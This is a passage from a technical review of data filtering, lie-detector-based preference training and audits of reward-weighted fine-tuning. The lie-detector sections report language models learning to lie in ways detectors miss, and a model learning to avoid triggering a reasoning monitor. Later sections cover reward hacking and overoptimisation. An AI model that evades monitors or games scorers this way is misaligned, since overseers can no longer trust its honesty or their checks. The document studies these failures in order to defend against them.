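Filters like the ones behind these results are still in use. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) audits several that researchers have documented and adopted, including the list of sexual vocabulary used to clean C4 and the toxicity classifier supplied with Dolma, an open recipe for pretraining data. A word list is the clearest case of scoring text by a surface feature, since it treats a health leaflet and a pornographic story alike if they contain the same listed words.

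### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Classifiers have had more success at keeping specific knowledge out of models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens after removing documents related to biological threats. Their simplest filter deleted every document with at least two terms from a blocklist. A second version ran a classifier on the flagged documents from the last stage of training and kept those it labeled harmless.

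The table shows accuracy on two tests of the removed knowledge. The second doesn't show the answer choices side by side, which makes guessing harder. A model without that knowledge should score about 25%.

| Filter | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | General knowledge, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, then classifier in the last stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

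The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. Earlier safeguards, applied after pretraining, had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

The blocklist alone removed 8.4% of pretraining documents, whereas the blocklist followed by the classifier at a threshold of 0.5 removed 0.9%. Based on the classifier's scores, about nine in ten of the documents that the blocklist removed were probably unrelated to the target. Removing them lowered the general knowledge score by about half a point.

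O'Brien and colleagues used a threshold of 0.0105 for their main classifier filter. If the classifier is calibrated, that threshold makes sense when missing a dangerous document is about 94 times as bad as losing a harmless one. They also released a model trained on data filtered at 0.5 but left it out of their main tests, so we can't tell whether the stricter threshold was necessary.

Their classifier detected a topic, which is a surface sign of danger. But here the topic is close to what the filter was meant to remove, because a document can hardly teach facts about viruses without discussing them. The test also favoured the filter, because the blocklist terms came from documents collected by the makers of the benchmark.

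O'Brien and colleagues contrast this with two other projects that filtered out toxic and generally harmful text. After safety fine-tuning, the models trained on the filtered text were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. A model can be rude without knowing any special facts, and it may need to have seen harmful behaviour to recognise and avoid it. This is a plausible explanation, but of only a few results.

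In a similar experiment at Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). On a test of harmful knowledge, the model's advantage over random guessing fell by 33%, while useful abilities remained. For example, if guessing gives 25% and the unfiltered model scores 40%, the filtered model would score about 35%, keeping two thirds of its advantage.

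A text's topic is a less reliable sign of harm when the same knowledge has good and bad uses. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) says that classifier filtering is hard to get right in such cases, but still safer than relying on current safeguards added after pretraining. In a post about GRAM, a method for controlling access to dual-use knowledge, Anthropic warns that some of this knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

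Labs publish much less detail about their production models. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering pretraining data, but none had explained exactly what they removed or how they checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and "not safe for work" material, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future work. "Not safe for work" is again a surface category, which includes much harmless material and misses most dangerous instructions. Labs have published even less about filtering fine-tuning data with a safety judge, so it is hard to know how well such judges work at the stage where reward weighting is most common.

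Even a filter that removes every suspicious example may leave a model able to produce harmful output. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), image generators still produced some unsafe images after the researchers removed every training image that any of their judges found suspicious. The rate of unsafe images was 23.1% with real photographs instead of synthetic ones. The paper suggests that the models combined elements of individually safe images into unsafe ones. Later fine-tuning also eroded the benefit of filtering. Language models may behave differently, but they too can combine harmless pieces of information.

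### Is a crude filter good enough?

Despite these faults, it is often reasonable to use the classifier as a mild filter, on the grounds that its mistakes are rare and other safeguards will catch what it misses. In the earlier example of 100,000 responses, such a filter removed most of the harmful ones and made those it missed only slightly more common. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist made far more mistakes and still worked, because the documents it wrongly removed were easy to do without.

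A low overall error rate can hide a very high one for a small group. African-American English makes up about 0.07% of the documents in C4, so a filter could delete all of it and raise its overall rate of wrongful rejection by no more than 0.07 percentage points. Practitioners therefore need to measure errors separately for each group whose language matters.

The other safeguards also have to miss different texts. If two safeguards each miss 10% of harmful texts independently, 1% get past both. If they miss the same texts, 10% do. Toxicity classifiers are especially likely to miss the same texts. Jigsaw, the Google unit that built Perspective, also released the comment data used to train Detoxify, the Dolma classifier and the second classifier that Welbl and colleagues applied to their models' output. Adding one of these to another provides less protection than you would expect from their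 separate accuracies.

O'Brien and colleagues tested a better combination, filtering with circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects. Their filtered models lacked dangerous knowledge but could still use it when a prompt supplied it. Circuit breaking largely prevented this, while filtering gave strong protection against further fine-tuning, to which circuit breaking was vulnerable. However, an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information defeated every defence they tried.

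A second check can also correct a classifier's false alarms. When Anthropic deployed a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, it flagged some harmless discussions of current events. Another tool reviewed several flagged conversations together and correctly identified these as harmless. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) describes a similar check used in building a dataset. Three classifiers scored each prompt, and people labelled those with an average harm probability between 0.35 and 0.65. Neither approach finds harmful texts that a classifier confidently accepts, because the first reviews only what the classifier flagged and the second only what the classifiers were unsure about. To find those texts, someone has to check a sample of accepted texts as well.

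The case for a crude filter only supports using the classifier to reject texts. It doesn't justify giving more weight to a text rated 99.999% likely to be safe than to one rated 99%. A practitioner who needs to rank the accepted texts should weight them by a separate quality score, not by the safety score.

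## Whether training on a detector's labels produces honesty

A lie is harder to filter out than an insult, because a false answer can be as polite and fluent as a true one. Some researchers therefore look for deception in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A detector trained on those numbers can score a dataset just as a toxicity classifier can, but a model trained on the scores may learn to tell lies that the detector misses. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested whether this happens and compared offline and online training on the same labels.

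### The DolusChat experiment

Cundy and Gleave used several leading language models to write DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each example has background facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children because of a faulty filter, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counts as deceptive only if the background facts directly contradict it.

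The researchers set aside 5% of the examples to train the detector, a logistic regression on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They could choose its detection rate, the share of lies it flags, by moving its threshold. The detector could catch most lies while flagging only 0.1% of truthful answers, but to catch more than 99% of lies it had to flag over 10% of truthful answers.

The remaining pairs needed labels for which answer was better. The experiment simulates a cheap labeller who can't spot lies and prefers them to the truth, and an expensive one who can spot them and prefers the truth. The expensive labeller sees only the answers that the detector flags. An undetected lie therefore scores 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. A random draw then decides which answer wins, with the lie's chance given by

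$$P(\text{lie wins}) = \frac{e^{s_{\text{lie}}}}{e^{s_{\text{lie}}} + e^{s_{\text{truth}}}}.$$

An undetected lie wins 73% of the time. The paper reports that a detected lie wins 5% of the time, but its scores give $e^{-1}/(e^{-1}+e^{1})$, or about 12%. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, a follow-up by Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), uses the same scores and reports 12%.

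Cundy and Gleave first used ordinary fine-tuning on the winning answers to produce the reference model. They then continued training with either DPO or group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an online method. DPO trained on the fixed pairs, with a small amount of extra fine-tuning on the winners. For GRPO, they trained a reward model on the same pairs. The current model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and GRPO reinforced those that the reward model scored above the group's average.

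Neither method used the detector again after labelling. For the evaluation, GPT-4o judged whether the trained models' answers to new questions were deceptive. Its judgments agreed with people's 91% of the time.

### Offline and online results

With GRPO, honesty depended heavily on the detection rate. When the detector caught more than 90% of lies, the trained model was mostly honest. Below about 75%, more than 85% of its answers were deceptive, and the detector used for labelling missed nearly all of these. Elsewhere the paper puts the change at 70% or 60%, so the exact point is uncertain. DPO models became less honest gradually as detection got worse, and fewer than 25% of their answers were deceptive at realistic detection rates.

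The paper gives exact figures for three models, each tested on 100 prompts.

| Method | Lies the detector caught | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Before this training, the Llama model gave deceptive answers 22% of the time. DPO at an 82% detection rate therefore made it somewhat more honest, but a DPO model near the 25% limit would be about as dishonest as the original.

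A strong KL penalty also kept models trained with GRPO honest. At a detection rate of about 70%, strengthening the penalty brought deception towards zero. With a very weak penalty, about 90% of answers were undetected lies, and the writing became repetitive. At a detection rate of about 90%, the penalty mattered much less. The strength of the penalty made no clear difference to models trained with DPO. At the 90% detection rate, their deception stayed below 10% even with a very weak penalty.

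### Why DPO stayed honest

Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. GRPO samples several answers to each question and gets direct feedback on which ones the reward model scores highly. DPO has only one fixed pair per question, which makes it hard to learn what distinguishes a successful lie. They add that DPO's results were fairly close to those of a model that simply lied as often as the labels favoured lies.

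The corrected 12% figure weakens that last comparison. If the detector catches a share $t$ of the lies, the lie wins in a share

$$0.73(1-t) + 0.12t = 0.73 - 0.61t$$

of the pairs. At a detection rate of 82%, that is 23%, but DPO's model lied only 15% of the time. The paper's 5% would make it 17%, and DPO would look like an almost exact copy of the labels. At 90% detection, lies win 18% of the pairs, while DPO's deception rate was below 10%. DPO was therefore more honest than its labels.

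DPO may have been following the majority of the pairs. By the same formula, the truth wins more than half the pairs whenever the detector catches more than about 38% of lies. A model that can't tell which lies the detector will miss then does best by always telling the truth. DPO seems to have learned little about which lies those are, but GRPO learned enough to lie 93% of the time at a detection rate of 57%, although the truth had won 62% of the pairs.

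A further test by Cundy and Gleave supports this account. They trained GRPO's reward model on the exact scores of 2, 1 and −1, instead of only on which answer won. GRPO then needed a detection rate above roughly 75% to produce an honest model, compared with roughly 60% for the ordinary reward model in the same test. The more accurate reward model made the outcome worse because it more closely reproduced the labelling rule's higher scores for undetected lies.

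The experiment still doesn't prove that generating new answers caused the difference. GRPO also had a separate reward model, a different loss and a bonus for varied output. Running DPO on fresh answers, or using GRPO's reward model to weight the fixed ones, would be a cleaner test. DPO may also have stayed honest partly because it learned less from the labels in general. DolusChat doesn't measure how useful an answer is, so we can't tell whether DPO's honesty came with the weaker performance that Lanchantin and colleagues found in offline methods.

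### What the first stage implies for weighted training

Cundy and Gleave's first training stage comes very close to score-weighted fine-tuning, though they didn't set out to test it. Fine-tuning on the winning answers gives each winner a weight of 1 and each loser a weight of 0. Averaged over the random draws, an answer's weight is its chance of winning, which is $e^s$ divided by the sum of $e^s$ for the two answers, where $s$ is an answer's score. This is exponential weighting at a temperature of 1, normalised within each pair.

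Cundy and Gleave found that this stage did little harm. The model's deception rate stayed roughly constant, or rose slightly, as the detection rate fell. They suggest that a model may not learn the pattern from one pass through noisy labels.

Hollinsworth and colleagues found a much larger effect when they repeated the process with the same Llama model and a detection rate of 70%. They had GPT-4o judge 200 answers at each stage, once with Cundy and Gleave's instructions and again with stricter ones.

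| Stage | Deceptive, original instructions | Deceptive, stricter instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.5% | 30% |
| After fine-tuning on the winning answers | 39% | 47% |
| After online training | 57.5% | 74% |

By either measure, roughly two fifths of the increase came from fine-tuning on fixed data, before online training began. At this detection rate, lies make up only 30% of the winning answers, so lies were more common in the fine-tuned model's answers than in its training data. Some of the extra lies may be invented details that the judge counted as deception. We can't attribute the disagreement between the papers to the judge, because they report almost the same rate for the untrained model under the original instructions.

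The stricter instructions also seem to be more accurate. For the online model, the two versions gave different verdicts on 33 answers, and a person who couldn't see either verdict agreed with the stricter version on 28 of them. Cundy and Gleave's figures may therefore understate deception, though nobody has shown by how much for DPO.

With sharper weights, the result depends on how the practitioner normalises them. The table shows lies' share of the total weight if the detector catches 70% of lies and each answer is weighted by $\exp(s/\lambda)$.

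| Temperature λ | Normalised within each pair | Not normalised | Pair's average score subtracted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 48% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 69% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 30% | 98% | 3% |

Normalising the weights within each pair stops lies that the detector missed from taking weight away from other questions. Without normalisation, at $\lambda = 0.2$, each of those lies gets about 150 times the weight of a truthful answer anywhere in the dataset. A perfectly flexible model would still lie on only about 30% of questions, but a real one could easily learn from these weights that lying is usually right.

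Subtracting the average score has the opposite effect, because a truthful answer scores 2 points more than a detected lie but only 1 point less than an undetected one. The most heavily weighted answers are therefore truthful ones from pairs where the detector caught the lie. This result depends on the particular scores, and it could reverse if cheap labellers preferred lies much more strongly.

### Larger models and mismatched detectors

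Hollinsworth and colleagues also extended the online experiment to Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with up to 32 billion. With a detection rate of 99%, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest, though the result for the largest comes from a single run. They didn't use DPO in this extension, so the results don't show whether the honesty seen with DPO holds at larger scales.

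Some of this improvement probably reflects how honest the models were to begin with. Before training, deception rates ranged from around 80% for the smallest models to below 20% for the largest. However, at detection rates of 80% or less, the larger reward models preferred undetected lies more strongly than the smaller ones did.

In most experimental conditions, the final model's deception depended about equally on the reward model's preference for undetected lies and on how deceptive the reference model already was. A KL penalty therefore helps only if the reference model is honest. In both papers, the reference model was fine-tuned on answers chosen with the detector's help, so mistakes in the detector's labels can weaken the penalty before online training starts.

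Detectors also worked less well on text unlike their training data. At a high detection rate, a detector trained on DolusChat's original answers, which leading models had written, wrongly flagged more than half of the truthful answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For Qwen models, detectors trained on a different honesty dataset flagged over 30% of DolusChat's truthful answers at a detection rate of 90%. With a fixed dataset, a practitioner can check for this problem before training by having people label a sample of it.

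False alarms did surprisingly little harm to the online models' honesty. A cheaper version of the method skips the expensive check and gives every flagged answer a score of −1, even if it is truthful. At detection rates of 90% or more, undetected deception was roughly 10% to 20%, about the same as with the expensive labeller. This result held even when the detector wrongly flagged about half of the truthful answers. In one run of this version, Cundy and Gleave saw deception rise again at a detection rate of 95%, but Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't reproduce this.

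Half of DolusChat's answers are lies, an artificial proportion that makes detection seem less useful in all these experiments than it might be, because even random checks catch many lies. By Cundy and Gleave's formula, a detector that catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of truthful answers gives lies an average score of −0.4. Using the same number of expensive labels on random answers gives lies an average of about 0.64. (The paper prints −0.29, which doesn't follow from its numbers.) Both averages are below the truth's score of 1, so either approach favours honesty.

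If only a tenth of the answers were lies, the same formula would give lies an average score of 0.98 under random checking, about the same as honest answers. With the detector, lies would still average −0.4.

Every comparison in these experiments also sets a truthful answer against a lie. Real preference data mostly compares answers that differ in many other ways, which could make it harder for a model to learn which lies the detector misses, and could also make the detector less accurate. Both papers train on DolusChat, and their models were already fairly honest from earlier training, so the detection rates at which these models became deceptive may not apply elsewhere.

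### Should detectors stay out of training?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, calls training against tools that read a model's internal workings "the most forbidden technique". The objection is that a detector used in training stops being an independent check, because we can't tell whether a model that passes has become honest or has learned to produce lies the detector misses. In an online experiment at OpenAI, a model trained against a monitor of its written reasoning learned to avoid triggering the monitor, which gives the concern some support.

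*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* accepts the objection to straightforward uses of this technique in language models, but defends research into other forms. Its example is the human brain. A person can feel bad because they believe a distant friend is suffering, even if they can't see the friend. On this view, the brain already uses internal beliefs as part of its reward signal.

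On the other side, *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that training against imperfect measures of good behaviour can help produce good behaviour. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* proposes training on some measures and keeping others out of training so that they remain useful for judging the result.

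A calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a held-back detector passes 90% of honest models and 20% of deceptive ones. If 10% of the models a developer might train are honest, a model that passes has a 33% chance of being honest. If training with a different detector raises the honest share to 50%, and the held-back detector still works as well, that chance rises to 82%.

But if the training also taught deceptive models to pass the held-back detector as often as honest ones, passing would not be evidence of honesty. A model that passed would have a 50% chance of being honest, or 10% if the training hadn't made any more models honest. The dispute therefore depends on how much honesty the training produces and whether it makes the held-back detector less reliable.

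Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, studied both questions using toxicity, which is easier to measure than honesty. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, on Gemma-3-1B, which has 1 billion parameters and no safety training. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments, and a probe picked the least and most toxic of the five. They then trained the model on these fixed pairs with DPO. In other versions, they used ten probes together or a classifier that read only the text.

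Detector accuracy in the table below is the chance that a probe scores a random toxic reply above a random harmless one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Scorer used for the pairs | Toxic replies after training | Accuracy of held-back probes | Accuracy of newly trained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 87% | 77% |
| One probe | 14% | 94% | 93% |
| Ten probes | 15% | 99% | 99% |

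The original model's replies were toxic 23% of the time, so all three versions reduced toxicity, and probes not used in training still worked. This is encouraging for combining fixed data with a held-out detector. But the researchers ran each version once and measured toxicity on only 100 prompts, so the differences between the three scorers could be due to chance.

The held-back probes were also not fully independent. They were trained on labels from the same text classifier that measured toxicity at the end, so they probably missed the same cases it did. A useful second detector needs labels from a different source as well as different examples.

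Wehner and Fritz also tried adding the probe's score to the ordinary fine-tuning loss as a penalty. The text was again fixed, but training recalculated the score from the model's changing activations at every step. The model could therefore lower the penalty without producing new text for the probe to judge. Fine-tuning on toxic comments raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it. The probe used in training was 94% accurate, compared with 97% without the penalty, while newly trained probes reached 97%.

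When a detector reads activations, a fixed dataset therefore gives the usual protection only if the scores are also fixed, rather than recalculated during training. Cundy and Gleave did this for DPO by scoring every answer once, using the original model's activations. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) studies a riskier setup, where a deception probe supplies part of the reward during online training. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, models can learn to evade such a probe, but a strong enough KL penalty or a suitable weight on the probe's score prevents this.

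Cundy and Gleave recommend using a detector for labelling only if it catches over 90% of lies on relevant data, and preferring training methods that explore little. They also recommend keeping the model close to an honest reference model and monitoring it with a method not used in training. The evidence supports these recommendations better than a complete ban on detectors in training, at least when the dataset and its scores are both fixed. It supports online training with a weak detector much less, since that produced the highest rates of deception in these experiments.

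## Checking the scorer, the weights and the trained model

Whoever approves a weighted training run should write down the checks, and what counts as failing them, before seeing any results, because people can easily find reasons to dismiss a bad result once they have seen it.

### Auditing the data by weight

Before training, people should read a sample of the responses accepted by the scorer. A uniform sample can miss the responses that most influence training. In the earlier example of a safety classifier and 100,000 responses, exponential weights at $\lambda = 0.02$ turned 200 missed harmful responses into 24% of the training mix. A uniform sample of 300 accepted responses would contain none of them about half the time. A sample of 300 drawn in proportion to the weights would contain about 72 harmful responses.

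This works because the chance that a weighted draw is harmful equals the harmful share of the training mix:

$$p = \frac{\sum_{i\ \text{harmful}} w_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The chance of making $n$ draws without finding a harmful response is $(1-p)^n$. A clean sample rules out, at 95% confidence, any share for which that chance is below 5%. This leaves

$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

So 300 clean draws support a harmful share below about 1%, and supporting 0.1% takes 3,000. One harmful response among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. (The auditor puts each response back after drawing it, so a very heavy one may come up several times, but nobody has to read it twice.)

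A uniform sample from the whole dataset gives an upper bound only on the harmful share of the original data. The upper bound for the weighted mix is $M$ times as high, where $M$ is the largest weight divided by the average weight. With $M = 10$, finding no harmful examples in 300 uniform draws is compatible with a weighted mix that is 10% harmful.

The auditor has to fix the sample size in advance, because if 1% of the mix is harmful, someone who keeps drawing samples of 300 has an even chance of getting a clean one within 14 attempts. Reviewers can also miss harmful responses. If they recognise only 80% of them, 300 clean draws support an upper limit of about 1.25% on the harmful share, instead of 1%. The auditor can measure how many the reviewers catch by adding some known harmful responses to the sample.

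The audit must use the weights that training actually applies. For A-LoL as published, that means drawing by the square of the advantage.

It also helps to read the hundred or so responses with the largest weights. Doing so doesn't set a limit on the mix, but it can reveal what the scorer overrates. Yu and colleagues describe a wrong answer that a reward model scored at the 99.8th percentile. It was long, worked through several mathematical steps and ignored the required format. According to a theorem in *Chasing the Tail* (2025), scoring errors in the high-reward region cause most of the damage. An average accuracy figure can hide these errors, and *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that pessimistic tests of a reward model predict the trained model's performance better than averages do.

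Baheti and colleagues read the 50 replies with the lowest advantages and ran an offensive-language classifier on the lowest 1,000, which flagged 118. That supports discarding those replies, but an approver needs to know about the replies with the highest advantages, which A-LoL imitates most.

The data pass if the sample meets the limit set in advance and $M$ is no higher than the planned cap. The approver should record $M$ and the effective sample size, because changing the temperature later alters both. If the data fail, the practitioner has to remove the harmful pattern or soften the weights before anyone draws a new sample.

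### Forecasting the gain

A small set of human ratings can also show whether the scores are worth training on. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, study the same reweighting that exponential weights perform on a fixed dataset. Let $d$ be the KL divergence of the weighted mix from the original data, and let $J$ be the quality of a response according to people. For small $d$, average quality rises by approximately

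$$A\sqrt{d} + Bd, \qquad A = \sqrt{2}\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(J, s)}{\sigma_s},$$

where $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of the scores. $B$ corrects for curvature, and a negative value means that the gain is starting to level off. Suppose human ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point and a correlation of 0.5 with the scores. At $d = 0.10$, the first term predicts a gain of about 0.22 points.

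Choi and colleagues estimated $A$ and $B$ from 30% of the items in each dataset and predicted the gain on the rest. When GPT-4o scored a set of summaries, reweighting raised the average human rating by 0.068 at $d = 0.10$, and the prediction was off by 0.012 on average. With shuffled scores, both $A$ and the actual gain were close to zero.

The forecast is meant for mild weighting, and most of the tests stop at a divergence of 0.10. In the example of five equally common answers, a temperature of 0.5 already gives a divergence of about 0.15, and a temperature of 0.1 gives about 1.15. When Choi and colleagues trained a model with DPO, the gain measured by a second reward model was only about half of what ideal reweighting would give at the same divergence. A forecast near zero is a good reason to stop, but the later checks are still needed when the forecast is high.

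### Temperatures and control runs

The practitioner should train at several temperatures, from mild to sharp, and have people or an independent scorer rate the answers from each run. Ideally, the training score and these ratings rise together as the weights sharpen. If the score keeps rising while the ratings level off or fall, the approver should go back to the last temperature at which both improved.

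A single mild run can't show this. *Chasing the Tail* reports that results can look acceptable at a small divergence and then collapse at a larger one if the scorer is wrong about high-reward responses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the same pattern in a toy model with a few possible outputs. When the scorer overrates rare bad outputs, the true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40 as optimisation gets stronger.

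Mild selection can also be unsafe. In the same toy model, if the scorer overrates an output that is already common, even tightly limited selection can lower the true reward to 0.04 while the score reaches 0.87. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained online whose accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of 476. Meanwhile, the training score rose and the KL divergence stayed below 0.01.

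A gain at every temperature could still come from the data and not from the scores. Li and colleagues, some of whose robots did well with wrong rewards, recommend training on wrong rewards as well as the true ones to separate the two effects. For weighted fine-tuning, this means repeating the run with three kinds of altered score:

- Shuffled scores keep the same set of weights but assign them to responses at random. If prompts have several responses, shuffling within each prompt preserves the prompt's total weight.
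- Constant scores turn the run into ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.
- Negated scores favour the responses that the scorer likes least. For linear weights, the practitioner should reverse the scores within their range, because negative weights would change the method as well as the scores.

| Result on the independent measure | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Real scores beat all three controls | The scores contributed to the gain |
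| Real, shuffled and constant scores do equally well | The gain came from the data |
| Shuffled scores do worse than constant ones | The weights leave too few effective examples |
| Negated scores do as well as real ones | The scores don't track quality, or the weights are too mild to matter |

The comparison has to use the independent measure, because the real run's weights favour the training score and it will nearly always score higher on that. With three runs of each kind, all three real runs would beat all three shuffled runs 1 time in 20 even if the real weights were no better than the shuffled ones.

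Li and colleagues also use the controls to estimate the helpful bias in the data as $J^*/(J^* - J_{\min})$, where $J^*$ is the best achievable result and $J_{\min}$ is the worst result from zero, random and negated rewards. A high value means the data lead to good behaviour almost regardless of the scores. If the best achievable result is 100, a worst control result of 90 gives a bias of 10, and a worst control result of 20 gives 1.25.

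Every control must start from the same model as the real run. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two versions of OLMo-2, an open language model, got different results over 16 paired repetitions, even though they trained on identical responses with identical random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) discusses why a model might improve with random rewards. Training may make it more confident in answers it already favours, and some models may have seen the test questions before.

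When the scorer is a safety classifier, the negated run trains a model on the most harmful responses in the dataset. The practitioner should keep that model isolated and delete it after the test.

The run passes if the model trained with the real scores beats those trained with shuffled and constant scores by more than the variation between repeated runs. If shuffled scores work as well, the model may still be good, but there is no reason to accept the added risk of weighting, so the approver should ask for ordinary fine-tuning instead.

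### Independent evaluation

After training, people should compare the trained model's answers with the starting model's on prompts that were not in the training data, without knowing which model wrote which answer. A second scorer can check many more answers than people can, provided it is likely to make different mistakes from the first.

A-LoL was evaluated with a reward model closely related to the one used in training. Both came from the same project and started from Pythia language models. The Reddit experiment had no separate scorer, so it is weak evidence that chatbots trained on downvoted replies became safer, even though their best safety score was 0.89, against 0.81 for the reference model.

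*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) has a similar problem. It acknowledges that the model it uses to judge quality is from the same family as the reward models under test and also supplied their labels. Part of the measured advantage could therefore reflect agreement with that model rather than with people.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how much reward models favour answers from their own model family. Reward models overrated these answers by 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations more than reward models from other families did. This bonus hardly grew with optimisation, so it should mostly cancel out when the approver compares one model before and after training, but it could distort a comparison between models from different families. The experiment isolated shared pretraining, so it doesn't show how much harm shared labels can do.

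The measured gain is sometimes larger with an outside judge. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), the improvement was 0.129 with the outside judge and 0.069 with the original judge from the same family, even though the original judge was more lenient where the two disagreed. That comparison covered only 12 tasks.

AI judges also need checking against people, because their ratings can show a clear winner where people see almost no difference. When Baheti and colleagues had GPT-4 judge helpfulness, A-LoL sequence won 55% of its comparisons and DPO won 41%. With human judges, they won 49% and 48%. GPT-4 agreed with the human majority 72% of the time.

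The approver should decide in advance how small a difference counts as a tie. *Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation* (2026), a study of job search, used a judge from another model family and a scoring guide not used in training. It treated differences within 0.03 as ties, based on the uncertainty in a sample of 1,000 examples. A model fails this check if the independent measure doesn't rise by more than the margin, however much the training score rises.

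### Comparing the two gains

Wang and colleagues calculate how much of the rise in the training score has no support from the independent measure:

$$\text{capture index} = 1 - \frac{\text{gain on the independent measure}}{\text{gain on the training score}}.$$

Both gains must be on the same scale, such as standard deviations of the starting models' results. An index of 0 means the independent measure rose as much as the training score, and an index above 1 means it fell. The researchers don't calculate the index when the training score has risen by less than 0.25 standard deviations, because dividing by a small gain makes the index unstable.

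In their online experiments, the index ended between 0.41 and 0.66. In one run it rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600, while the independent measure peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, without clearly falling. An approver who waited for quality to drop would have missed the problem, so a steadily rising index should count as a warning.

### Changes in the answers

The trained model's answers can show what the scorer rewarded. Wang and colleagues asked their models about 300 nonexistent studies, laws, towns and other things. Models trained with one reward model invented details in 97% to 100% of cases. Models trained with another became evasive. They left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, compared with 10% and 21% before training, and typically explained how to look up the answer instead. A safety classifier might well rate such answers as safe, so the test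 prompts should include harmless questions with known answers.

Answers can become shorter or longer. PPO's replies in the A-LoL experiment became very short, while one group of models in Wang and colleagues' experiments went from 218 tokens per answer to 847. By the end of training, the model in *Better Call Reward* wrote 86 more words per answer and used more citations and legal jargon, but its accuracy had fallen by 43 percentage points. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to favour apologies, which the language model then kept producing.

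Baheti and colleagues divided the number of distinct word pairs by the total number of pairs to detect uniform answers. The ratio was 0.47 for the preferred replies in the test set, 0.46 for A-LoL sequence and 0.29 for DPO. This kind of ratio tends to be higher for shorter text, which probably explains why PPO's brief replies had the highest ratio for single words. The approver should therefore compare samples of equal length.

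Fixed data make these changes easier to trace, because the approver can calculate average length, the rate of apologies and similar features of the weighted mix before training. If apologies appear in 5% of the original data and 20% of the mix, the scorer is rating answers with apologies higher. If the mix looks normal but the model's answers are much shorter or more alike, the problem arose during training. Either result is a reason to withhold approval until someone explains it.

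### Choosing between two models

In this invented example, a practitioner trains models A and B from the same starting model. Compared with the starting model, the share of replies that the training classifier passes rises by 12 percentage points for model A, but the share that people judge safe rises by only 1 point. For model B, the two shares rise by 6 and 5 points.

The approver should choose B. Human judgement is a much better measure of safety than the classifier, and by that measure B improved five times as much as A. The capture index is 0.92 for A and 0.17 for B. If A differs only in using a lower temperature, its sharper weighting caused overoptimisation, raising the score by another 6 points while making the model 4 points less safe.

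Choosing between A and B depends on having enough human judgements. If people judged 80% of the starting model's replies safe, A is at 81% and B at 85%. With 200 replies per model, the difference between A and B is about one standard error and could easily be chance. With about 680 each, the same difference would just reach the usual 95% threshold. Severity matters too, because B would be the worse choice if its remaining failures included workable instructions for making a poison.

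### When the run needs a new approval

The approval does not cover new data from the trained model, because the auditor never sampled them. Suppose 3,000 clean draws supported a harmful share of at most 0.1%, and the trained model reproduces the audited mix exactly. If the same scorer then selects from the model's output with $M = 10$, the harmful share of the second mix could reach 1%. A second round therefore needs a new audit and control runs that start from the new model.

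The approval also no longer holds if the model is later trained online on the same score, even if the scorer hasn't changed. Cundy and Gleave's lie-detector experiments show that online training can give much worse results than offline training with the same labels.

Online training needs repeated checks. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced the training score with the independent score for a random 20% of answers and mildly penalised answers with inflated scores. Judges preferred the resulting model to the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 67% for a model trained without these checks. The researchers used separate judges because the independent score had become part of training. An approver also needs a new independent scorer once someone has trained on the old one or used it repeatedly to choose between models.

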